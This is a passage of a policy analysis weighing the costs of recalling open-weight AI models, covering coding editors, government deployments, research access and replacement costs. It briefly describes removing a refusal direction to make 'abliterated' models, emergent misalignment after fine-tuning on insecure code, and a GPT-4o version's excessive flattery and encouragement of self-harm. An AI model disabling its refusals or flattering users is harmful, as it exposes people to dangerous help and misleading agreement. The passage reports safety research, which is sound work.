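Several reports have said, broadly correctly, that two American code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, run on Chinese open models, but some name the wrong developer or go beyond the evidence. Both companies released their own coding models in October 2025. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* said that users had seen Chinese text in Cursor's output and that Windsurf had confirmed using a model from Z.ai, but its only evidence for the confirmation was a congratulatory post by Z.ai. Willison wrote at the time, in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, that neither company seemed willing to share details of its base model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* later stated as fact that both editors had integrated models from Zhipu (Z.ai's former name).

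Cursor's Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, made by another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this in March 2026 after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose the model after comparing candidates on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they ran. Cursor's *Composer* page lists the same base for Composer 2.5.

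Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, now owns Windsurf and has turned the editor into a product called Devin Desktop. Cognition discloses its base models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model of that name from Kimi K2.7, and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) names Kimi K3 as the base of the model released on 24 November. Cursor and Windsurf have therefore both shipped models derived from Moonshot's, but the claim about Z.ai remains unconfirmed for Cursor and poorly supported for Windsurf's 2025 model.

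In these editors, the model reads a project's files, changes them, and runs commands and tests. If a purge covered Moonshot's models, programmers would find Composer or SWE-2.1 missing from the menu and have to pick another model. Code the models had already written would stay in their projects.

A purge would also be easy to enforce against Cursor, because its customers never receive the weights. European regulators could address the company directly. It says only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, so its own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. That is far more than the one-third threshold at which the Commission counts a company as a provider.

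The hosted substitutes are better at coding. In Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 test, models make changes to real open-source projects and are graded on whether the result is good enough to merge. Cognition's SWE-2.1 scored 41.3 percent, compared with 47.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 43.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Opus 5.5 also beat SWE-2.1 on the four other general coding tests that Cognition listed. These are Cognition's own figures, and it has little reason to overstate its competitors' scores. Cognition's customers would mainly lose a low price and, in the fastest version, answers at ten times the usual speed.

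Cursor's users also have a strong replacement in Grok 4.6. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the two companies now develop the Grok models together. Composer 2.5 scored 25.6 percent on an earlier version of FrontierCode in July, and Grok 4.6 scored 48 percent on the same test in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

A company is in a much worse position if it wants to run a coding model on its own machines but is not allowed to use a Chinese one. On FrontierCode 2.0, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 scored 19.9 percent, while Muse Spark Open, the best American model with public weights in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), scored 6.2 percent. The gap depends on the test. On DeepSWE, Muse Spark Open scored 60 percent and a small Chinese model from Z.ai scored 63.4 percent. Cognition trained SWE-2 Flash from an American model, Inkling-Small, and it reached 24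 percent on FrontierCode, which shows how much a specialist company can improve a weak base model. But Cognition has withheld the weights because attackers could use the model's hacking skills, and it plans to share the weights only with selected partners and researchers.

Brian Chesky, chief executive of the travel company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. The agent combined 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. If Qwen were recalled, Airbnb could send its requests to one of the others, and a guest who wanted a refund might notice only a slower reply. A small shop that relied on a single fine-tuned model would have to put customers through to staff until it had tested a replacement.

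Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in production. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* quotes Coinbase's chief executive as saying that using them cut the company's AI spending by nearly half even as its use of AI rose. Removing the models would affect a company like that more through higher costs than through changes to its product.

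### Companies that changed models quickly

The code editor Windsurf has already been through something like a small recall. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought capacity from other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Some customers had trouble reaching Claude for a while, but the editor kept working.

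Since then such switches have become routine. In June 2026, Cognition added Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2 to Devin's menu alongside hosted models, and customers could switch between the models in seconds. Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026) reported scores of 39.5 percent for Kimi and 43 percent for GLM on a FrontierCode test, close to GPT-5.5's 44.8 but below Claude Opus 4.8's 51.8. Cognition also replaced the base of its own main model, going from Kimi K2.7 in July to Kimi K3 in September.

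This is good evidence that one company can lose one model without much harm, at least in coding. It is less helpful for judging a wide recall. Windsurf was short of capacity in 2025, but it was searching for more on its own. After a recall of all capable open-weight models, thousands of companies would approach the same few hosted providers in the same week. Cognition switched quickly in 2026, but it was moving from one Moonshot model to the next, so its methods and much of its software carried over.

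The table lists the main substitute for each use. It assumes that general-purpose models are defined as the Commission defines them.

| Use | One supplier's models recalled | All capable open-weight models recalled | All general-purpose models recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Another open speech model, after retraining | A hosted note-taking service | Dictation, with a person writing the note |
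| Captions | Another open speech model | Whisper, if it falls below the line; otherwise a closed speech model | Whisper or another speech-only model |
| Translation | Another open translation model | Small open models, or closed ones that work offline | Models that only translate |
| Home assistant | Another open speech or language model | Smaller open models | An engine with a fixed list of commands |
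| Image generation | Flux in place of Stable Diffusion, or the reverse | A hosted generator | Drawing by hand, stock pictures and perhaps the first Stable Diffusion |
| Coding | Another open or hosted model | A hosted model | Editors with rule-based suggestions only |
| Customer service | Another open or hosted model | A hosted model | Staff and scripted menus |

### The hardest cases

It is difficult to delete or replace a model on a device that has no network connection. Suppose a ship's crew uses an open model to translate equipment manuals at sea. If they delete it as the law requires, they can't download another until they reach port. A permitted substitute may exist, such as a small translation model or a closed one under licence, but somebody has to install it before the old one is deleted. For equipment that technicians visit once a year, a deadline of a few weeks would mean either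 a long gap in service or widespread non-compliance.

Some organisations have a connection but are not allowed to send their data over it. Defence contractors, hospitals and banks may keep certain systems air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. An open-weight model can run inside such a system, and a hosted service could not replace it there. A closed model sometimes could. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini that customers can install in their own data centres, including disconnected ones. Such products suit large organisations with the hardware to run them. A two-doctor practice that transcribes consultations on a laptop would more likely fall back on the dictation built into its operating system, which lacks the training on drug names.

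Security teams also face the problem that hosted models may refuse security work, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Brookings, Hugging Face instead used a copy of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. A purge of Z.ai's models would have removed that copy as well. Cognition now offers defenders a less restricted model, SWE-2.1 Cyber, but it would not help if Moonshot's models were also banned, because it too descends from Kimi K3.

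For people who rely on captions, even a short interruption means missing what others can hear. When the British charity RNID surveyed people with hearing loss for its *Subtitle It Report* (2023), 79 percent said they felt frustrated when they could not access television programmes, 59 percent felt excluded and 30 percent felt angry. The survey was about broadcasters' on-demand services rather than AI captions, but it gives some idea of how people would react if a broadcaster dropped automatic subtitles because of a recall.

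A recall would disrupt captions for live conversation less than captions for broadcasts. Android phones have captioned speech on the device since 2019 and iPhones since 2022, using closed models that an open-weight recall would not affect. Even a recall of all general-purpose models should not affect them if they only transcribe. These captions help people who speak a supported language and own a fairly recent phone. Others may depend on Whisper or a derivative of it because no company has built captions for their language.

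People whose speech is hard to understand are the most exposed to a recall. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. Someone with such a condition can get better results from a model fine-tuned on recordings of their own voice, but no supplier stocks a replacement for a personalized model. If the recordings survive, a relative or therapist with the right skills could train another lawful model on them. Until that is done, the person may be unable to dictate a message or make themselves understood through a device.

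## What would governments and researchers lose?

Governments mostly choose open-weight models to keep documents on their own machines and to keep services running regardless of what a foreign supplier decides. A recall would take away both advantages, but it would affect fewer public bodies than the political debate suggests, because some well-known government systems run on closed models. Researchers would lose more, since many of them study the weights directly, which they can't do through a hosted service.

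### Public bodies that run open models

One of the largest confirmed deployments is in the US Army. Its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began work on a chatbot called CamoGPT in late 2023 and put it into service in spring 2024. Comanse (2025) reports in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, an army magazine article, that it has 75,000 users. The small team behind it hosts models published by Meta, Google and Mistral instead of training its own. It hosts them on both the military's unclassified network and SIPRNet, which carries secret material. Soldiers can't paste classified documents into a public chatbot, and in 2024 few companies had clearance to offer closed models on such networks.

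The Army now has more alternatives. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million staff, with Google's Gemini as its first model. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026), the Air Force then decided to retire its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, and the Marine Corps began moving to the new platform. The Army kept CamoGPT but returned it to research use. The Army also runs a separate workspace with more than 23 approved industry models. If a purge came now, most CamoGPT users could do their unclassified work with another chatbot.

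Soldiers without a network connection could not switch to a hosted model. In August 2026 the same Army centre and a company called EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model for machines with no network connection. They fine-tuned it on army data, some of it from CamoGPT. In its announcement, which Intelligence Community News carried as *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the company claims up to 37 percent fewer errors, the best result from six tests that the partners wrote. An earlier EdgeRunner model, described in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), is a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so a recall of OpenAI's open models would cover it. The developers are measuring how often their models refuse requests, since a question that sounds dangerous from a consumer may be routine for a soldier.

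A government that recalled a model would be most likely to exempt its armed forces. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Exempt forces could keep their models, but they would have fewer new ones to build on if developers stopped publishing them.

Civilian departments would find an exemption harder to obtain. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes a system at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, where Emily Lambert is a data scientist. The department feared that public AI tools might expose its positions in trade negotiations or personal data from businesses, so it runs open models on its internal data platform, which has no connection to the public internet. Its analysts wanted to sort the articles of trade agreements by topic, extract data from long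 documents and work through replies to consultations. Lambert mentions Llama and Mistral as examples of the more powerful models they needed but does not name the ones they chose.

The first trial had 15 users. The platform runs on rented Amazon servers, so the department already trusts an American company to hold its data. A closed model inside the same private network could probably offer similar confidentiality, if the contract were strict enough. After a purge, the department would need to sign a new contract and rewrite some software.

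Other American evidence is limited. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, included Llama in its government-wide programme. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) stresses that agencies can use the models free of charge, but the arrangement does not show how many do. FedScoop reported in 2024 that Homeland Security Investigations had tested open-source models for law enforcement and planned to continue. This confirms a pilot, but not that officers depend on the models.

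France's main trial of an AI assistant for civil servants used closed models, so a recall of open-weight models would leave that assistant running. The government gave civil servants 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the official evaluation, the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). The agreement for the trial, published by the Ministère de l'Économie (2025), specifies Mistral's proprietary models on a certified French cloud. The government has promised a single "sovereign" assistant for all public staff by the end of 2026, but according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, it has not disclosed where the service will run.

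The French armed forces also have an agreement with Mistral, which extends to bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, quotes the company as saying that its products will run on France's own infrastructure. Those products could use open or closed weights. Developers also sometimes publish weights that they previously kept private. On 29 October 2026, for example, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*. If a ministry already ran a model under a private licence, a recall of open-weight models could cover its copy from the day the developer published the weights.

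Chinese public bodies adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks of the company's release of R1 in January 2025. Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 DeepSeek-based assistants for administrative work. According to a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* that spring, at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models. A hospital that installs such a model on its own servers can keep patient records on site. An American or European recall would not bind any of these users, so they would bear its costs only if China joined the recall.

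### National models built on foreign weights

Several governments have paid for language models suited to their region, and most of those described here started from foreign weights. Singapore's SEA-LION is one of two national models in a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars. It is meant to work well for Southeast Asia, and Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. A hosted model can answer in Thai or Malay too, but local developers could not alter it freely or run it without paying a foreign company.

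IMDA, the government agency that launched the programme, lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as foundations for the SEA-LION family, so TechNode (2025) went too far in reporting that the programme had dropped Meta's model and switched to Qwen. But the May 2026 version depends on Qwen both for its starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, and for the much larger model it was trained to imitate, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. The training examples covered English and seven regional languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese.

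If Qwen and its derivatives were purged, the team would have to delete the starting model, the larger teacher model and the finished model. It would keep its training examples and could repeat the work on Gemma with a different teacher, which would be much cheaper than starting from nothing. Developers who had built products on the Qwen version would then have to test the replacement in each language they served.

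Supporters of a recall could also cite SEA-LION as evidence. AI Singapore, a state-funded body, published this fairly capable model under a licence with almost no conditions. It warns that it has not aligned the model for safety and tells developers to do that themselves.

Chile led a similar project for Latin America, Latam-GPT, which it unveiled in February 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) describes it as a bid to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. The developers built it on the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. An inspector could easily find it, because LatamGPT publishes the model as "Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0". Meta's licence requires developers to put "Llama" at the start of the names of models built on Llama.

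Users would lose less from a recall of Latam-GPT than the project's ambitions imply. vgaraujov's *Local Knowledge at a Price* compared the model with its Llama base and two newer, smaller models. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, Latam-GPT scored 69.0 in Spanish and Llama scored 75.4. Latam-GPT beat Llama on only one of the general tests listed, a set of Spanish healthcare exam questions, and by less than a point. Its strength was knowledge of Latin American food, geography and traditions, measured on a test from the same project. Someone who wants help with a letter could switch to a newer model and get better results, but a teacher preparing lessons on local customs might not.

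In Spain, a public centre in Barcelona trained ALIA-40b from scratch and, according to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*, published the training scripts with the weights. A recall of Meta's or Alibaba's models would not cover ALIA-40b, but a recall of all capable open-weight models might, depending on the capability threshold. Training from scratch therefore protects a government only against measures aimed at other developers' models.

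### A model that no foreign supplier can switch off

The sovereignty argument is that a government should not rely on a service that another country can end. For example, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on orders from the US government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable at the end of June. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

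Al Carns, a British Labour MP, complained that British researchers had been studying Fable, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware. Studies, tests and pilots can usually wait two or three weeks. The order would have done much more damage if the hospitals had relied on Fable for daily care.

Five days after the order, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, says that other countries worried mainly about an American "kill switch" and less about what the model could do. It predicts that governments will seek guaranteed access to foreign models while building a backup in case that access fails. The backup may be a domestic model or a modified foreign open one, and it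 can be worth having even if it is weaker than the hosted service. A recall of open-weight models would remove the backup and leave the hosted service under foreign control.

Running a closed model on government premises gives some of the same protection. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) points out that such a model still belongs to its provider. The provider can refuse to renew the licence or supply updates, but it can't instantly switch off a copy on a disconnected machine. The difference between open and closed models is therefore smaller for a defence ministry with its own data centre than for a town council that rents all its computing.

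Having the weights also does little to secure the next version. Sharma argues that countries become dependent on a supplier because they must return to it for future releases. A saved copy of Qwen would still translate forms as well as before, but it would not gain a later model's ability to handle new kinds of task. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. It would deepen if the ministry's modified models, software and staff training all came to depend on one Chinese model family.

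A government may also lack the machines to run a model it has downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. A ministry that can't afford the hardware to run it has to rely on a cloud company. Sharma notes that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. A ministry that uses a large hosting business for Kimi K3 also depends on Moonshot, because the licence requires such businesses to have a separate agreement with the company.

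The sovereignty argument is strongest against a recall that covers only open-weight models. Countries without a leading AI company would lose the models they hold in reserve, while the United States and China would keep powerful hosted models and could sell or deny access to them. A recall of all general-purpose models would take more services away from those countries, but it would not widen their gap with the United States and China in the same way.

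### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining how it computes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can normally see only the output of a hosted model, but if they have the weights, they can also record the activations, change some of them partway through and see how the answer changes.

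*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, supports both sides of the debate about a recall. For each of 13 open chat models, the researchers averaged the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers learned something about how refusal works, but they also described a cheap way to disable it, which people have since used to make "abliterated" models that no longer refuse.

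Other researchers test whether a certain kind of text makes a model dangerous by training two models that differ only in whether they saw that text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments of this sort. Some teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the training data. One filter took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that a filter did not work on gpt-oss. The paper describes such results as hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they filtered. Some hosted services offer fine-tuning, but the provider chooses the method and may reject the data, and fine-tuning cannot undo what a model saw in its original training.

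Researchers can replicate a study exactly only if the model stays the same. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored an earlier version after outside tests found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. A psychologist who had tested the faulty version could not have tested it again. With an open-weight model, the psychologist could publish the model file's hash and the settings, and another team could run the same model years later, although differences in hardware can still change some answers slightly.

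Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, argues against special legal treatment for open-source AI in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. The article still lists stability, reproducibility and the avoidance of data contamination among the benefits of open models for AI researchers. A contaminated model was trained on the test questions, so a high score may only reflect memory. Researchers can check for contamination properly if the developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute does for its OLMo models, but not with weights alone, such as Qwen's.

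A purge could also stop researchers from checking the methods inspectors would use to enforce it. For instance, the accuracy of the test that compares two models' weights was measured on open-weight models. If a purge covered those models, the published figures would remain available, but only exempt bodies could lawfully repeat the comparisons. A company accused of keeping a banned derivative would then have good reason to question the test's error rate.

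Researchers in other fields also have reason to keep models on their own machines when their data is confidential. America's federally funded research and development centres work for government agencies and handle sensitive documents. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) describes analysing documents there with OnPrem.LLM, a free toolkit that can run local models on networks with no outside connection. The toolkit also works with cloud services, so it would still be useful after a recall. However, its users would need a cloud service approved for each set of documents, and for some there might be none.

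Universities share AI systems to save money. In early 2026 the French consortium ILaaS served its members five open-weight models and one closed model, Mistral Medium. If ILaaS had to remove the open-weight models, its users could switch to Mistral Medium for ordinary writing and summarising, but researchers who study how models work could not use it for that research unless Mistral let them see the weights.

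### Safety research among the losers

A recall would stop some of the research aimed at the danger that motivates it. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Before such releases, outsiders had to study weaker models or accept what the leading companies reported about their own models.

Outside researchers have contributed to the study of emergent misalignment, partly by using open-weight models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do with great power. The team got this result with GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and with an open Qwen model. Other researchers then examined the activations of Qwen models and found a direction that controlled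 much of the behaviour. OpenAI did a comparable analysis of GPT-4o, which no one else could do without the weights.

OpenAI's work shows that a recall would not end safety research, since companies could keep studying any of their own models that the recall let them keep. But outsiders could no longer check the companies' conclusions in the same way, and much of the academic work would stop.

A recall would probably hinder other safety research while it was still needed. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, many of which concern how to stop people from removing safeguards or how to trace altered copies. These problems exist largely because anyone can download the weights. Much of this work would lose its purpose if every copy disappeared, but illegal copies would more likely survive. Defenders would then still need the research, and law-abiding researchers would no longer have the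 models to work on.

### Copies for licensed laboratories

A government could license some laboratories to keep copies of a recalled model. Atkinson has proposed a similar exemption for research, but from liability rather than from a recall. To qualify, an institution would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is scientific research. It could release its work only to verified researchers at nonprofit institutions, for non-commercial use and on share-alike terms.

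This would preserve a good deal of university research. But one of the two sources Casper and colleagues cite for safety research on R1 is Goodfire, a company that would fail the nonprofit condition. Their author list includes people from Hugging Face and from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A workable licence would therefore have to depend more on the project and its security than on the institution's legal form. It would also have to let people fine-tune models and remove safeguards, since researchers need to attempt such changes to measure a model's resistance to tampering.

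The next difficulty is theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A scheme with a few guarded sites would be safer, because Meta had sent the files to each of the many applicants it approved. A leak after a recall would also do less damage than the 2023 leak, because old copies of the same model would probably still be circulating. It would do more damage if the laboratories also received unpublished models.

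Laboratories could keep the weights and let outsiders send in experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project based at Northeastern University, already works roughly this way. Researchers send it instructions to read or change a model's activations and get back the results, so they don't need their own hardware to run the model. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

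| Kind of work | Ordinary hosted service | Experiments sent to a licensed laboratory | Own copy under licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internal activity | Not normally possible | Possible, within what the laboratory's software permits | Possible |
| Controlled changes to training | Only the provider's own form of fine-tuning | Possible, but expensive for the laboratory | Possible, if the licence allows training |
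| Exact replication | Only while the provider keeps the same version | Possible while the laboratory keeps the files and grants access | Possible |
| Confidential data | Depends on the contract and the law | Difficult, because the data has to leave its owner | Possible, if the data's owner has the licence |

The exemption therefore works best for interpretability and replication, which need few copies. It is least suited to work on confidential data, because every hospital or agency that wanted to analyse its own records would need a licence and a way to secure the weights. If thousands of organisations held licences, the recall would start to look like a registration scheme.

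Licensing would also limit who can test published results. A doctoral student who doubts a well-known result can now download the model and test the result over a weekend. Under licensing, the student would have to apply for access, have a supervisor who already had it, and perhaps get permission from the laboratory whose result was in doubt. The licensing body could reduce that problem by reserving time for replications and letting someone other than the original team approve them.

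The scope of the recall would determine how long the stored models stayed useful. If companies kept building hosted models, laboratories with only old open models would soon be studying systems quite unlike those in use, unless the law required companies to hand over newer weights. Under a general halt to AI development, the stored models would stay useful much longer, and researchers could spend years working out how the existing models behave.

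## What does it cost to replace a model that is built into a product?

A company that must remove a model from a product pays for several separate things. Written as a sum, the cost for one product is:

Cost of recall = finding the model + choosing and testing a substitute + repeating the fine-tuning + renewing certification + installing the substitute + (new yearly running cost − old yearly running cost) × years + lost service − what the company would have spent anyway

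The switching cost is the one-off cost of the work from finding the old model to installing the new one. The years counted should end when the company would have dropped the old model anyway, because higher bills after that date are not due to the recall. The sum gives the cost of a purge. A freeze costs less at first and more as products age.

### Finding, testing and retraining

Companies rarely publish what it costs them to change models. The best evidence comes from developers who had to replace a hosted model because its provider switched it off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 94 percent of the changes tied to models already switched off, developers had to edit the program itself, not just a settings file. In 26 percent, the model's name appeared in three or more files.

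The size of the edit depended on what the application did. The median change added 6 lines of code if the application only sent prompts to the model, 63 if the model also operated other tools, 155 if the application searched a store of documents, and 693 if the developers had fine-tuned the model. Only 62 of the changes involved fine-tuning, so the last figure is rough. A smaller sample checked by hand gave 7 lines for the simplest applications and between 224 and 411 for the other kinds.

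Even a six-line change has to be tested, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompts. Tursio, a company that sells a search tool for business databases, built its product on GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts failed 2 percent of the company's tests on GPT-4.1 and 2.7 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. Some failures were small but serious for a database tool, such as inventing a column. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio also put together 110 questions for future moves, based on its customers' real queries, but staff still had to check them by hand.

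Verint, which sells software to call centres, has to replace retired models roughly once a year. One of its products answers staff questions from company documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a replacement. The team started with models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost, then dropped those that could not reliably produce the required output format. It compared the rest with the old model on how often they answered correctly or declined to answer, and on speed and style.

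Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand, and the team used their grades to estimate how often its automatic scoring was wrong. With that estimate, the team could test about a dozen options without reading every answer. Verint moved most of the product to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that was cheaper and faster than Claude 3 Haiku and answered more questions correctly. A forced replacement can therefore improve a product, though Verint could choose from both open and closed models.

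Fine-tuning is harder to carry over, though the computing is often cheap. OpenAI lists a price of $5 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1 mini, so a single pass through 50 million tokens would cost $250. But OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 mini shuts down eight days later, and OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. A company that lost its fine-tuned Qwen could not rebuild it at OpenAI. It could try to get the same behaviour from a hosted model with long instructions and examples, or look for another provider that still offers training. But many of those providers fine-tune open-weight models, which a wide recall would also remove.

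### Certification

In regulated fields, a company may also have to show a regulator that the new model works. In the United States, the maker of a medical device needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing a model that spots fractures would almost certainly require clearance, but for a model that reads the device's menu aloud, the maker could probably just record why clearance wasn't needed.

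The application fee for the most common kind of clearance was about $26,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, with a large discount for small companies. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. Gathering the evidence usually costs far more than the fee. The maker of the fracture detector might need a fresh set of X-rays, and radiologists to label them, to show that the new model was as good as the old one.

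The extra cost is hard to estimate. Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed more than 200 American device companies in 2010 and put the average cost of bringing a product to market by this route at $31 million. The industry supported the survey, and the figure covers the whole development of a new device, so it is a poor guide to the cost of changing one component of a device already on sale.

Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a device maker can describe planned changes to an AI model in its original application, along with the tests it will run, and then make those changes without applying again. This helps makers that expect to retrain a model on new data. It would help in a recall only if the maker had included a switch to a different base model in its plan.

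The European Union's transitional rules could make a recall much more expensive for older devices. Devices certified under the previous law may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if the maker does not significantly change the design. Under EU guidance, a changed algorithm is a significant change, so the maker would need a full certificate under the newer law, which commonly takes more than a year. The guidance exempts corrective measures that a national authority has accepted, but it was written with faulty devices in mind, and a maker could not be sure that removing a lawful and working model would qualify.

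Many products used in medicine avoid all this. Software that only writes down what a doctor dictates is generally not a medical device in the United States. In England, NHS guidance from 2025 says that products that also summarise a consultation probably are medical devices. The dictation company could therefore replace Whisper after ordinary testing, but might have to update its safety documents before replacing the language model that writes the summaries. Carmakers and banks have similar duties. UN rules require carmakers to check whether a software update affects a vehicle's approval, and American supervisors told banks in 2011 to have models validated by people who had not developed them.

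### Running costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, or 87 percent less.

They attribute much of the gap to competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter and could undercut each other, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. A wide recall would remove this competition along with the models, so current prices for hosted models may understate what companies would pay afterwards.

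A company's bill could also rise by much less than the eightfold increase that the average gap of 87 percent implies. OpenAI now sells a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Its input price is less than half the 2025 average for open models. A company that uses a small open model to sort emails might pay no more after switching to Luna. The gap is also smaller than average at the top of the market. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* put its cost at roughly 40 percent below that of leading American models.

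Companies that host a model themselves pay for hardware and staff instead of tokens. Their cost per token depends heavily on how busy the machines are, since an idle processor costs as much to rent as a working one.

### Lost service and spending that would have happened anyway

Kim's data also show that developers often miss the deadline. An estimated 82 percent of the moves away from retired models came after the provider had switched the model off. Of these late changes, only 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown and 55 percent within three months. Coders who read a sample judged that only 40 percent of the genuine late changes were repairs to a working service, and many of the others may have concerned applications that hardly anyone used. Some failures went unnoticed. One application for identifying dog breeds hid the error and labelled every dog "Golden Retriever".

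Developers seem much more likely to switch in time when they get longer notice. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89 percent of the moves away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only 13 percent of the moves were late. The length of notice may not explain the whole difference, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, and developers may plan a rewrite earlier than they plan changing a model's name. Still, a government that wanted to reduce lost service would do better to set a deadline closer to a year than to two months.

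A self-hosted model would keep working after a recall deadline until somebody deleted it, so a company that missed the deadline would be breaking the law without its customers noticing.

The net cost of a recall excludes what a company would have spent anyway. OpenAI retires generally available models, promising at least six months' notice, so its customers already pay for regular replacements. A recall just before Verint's yearly change would bring forward work the company had already planned, while one just after it would make Verint pay for an extra round of testing.

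The deduction is smaller for companies that host their own models, because nobody forces them to change. For example, OpenAI will switch off whisper-1, its hosted version of Whisper, on 26 February 2027. Everyone who uses it has to move by then, but companies that run the downloaded weights do not.

### A transcription service

Suppose a company uses Whisper on rented processors to transcribe 500,000 hours of recorded speech a year. If a purge covered every open-weight speech model, the company would have to buy transcription from a hosted service.

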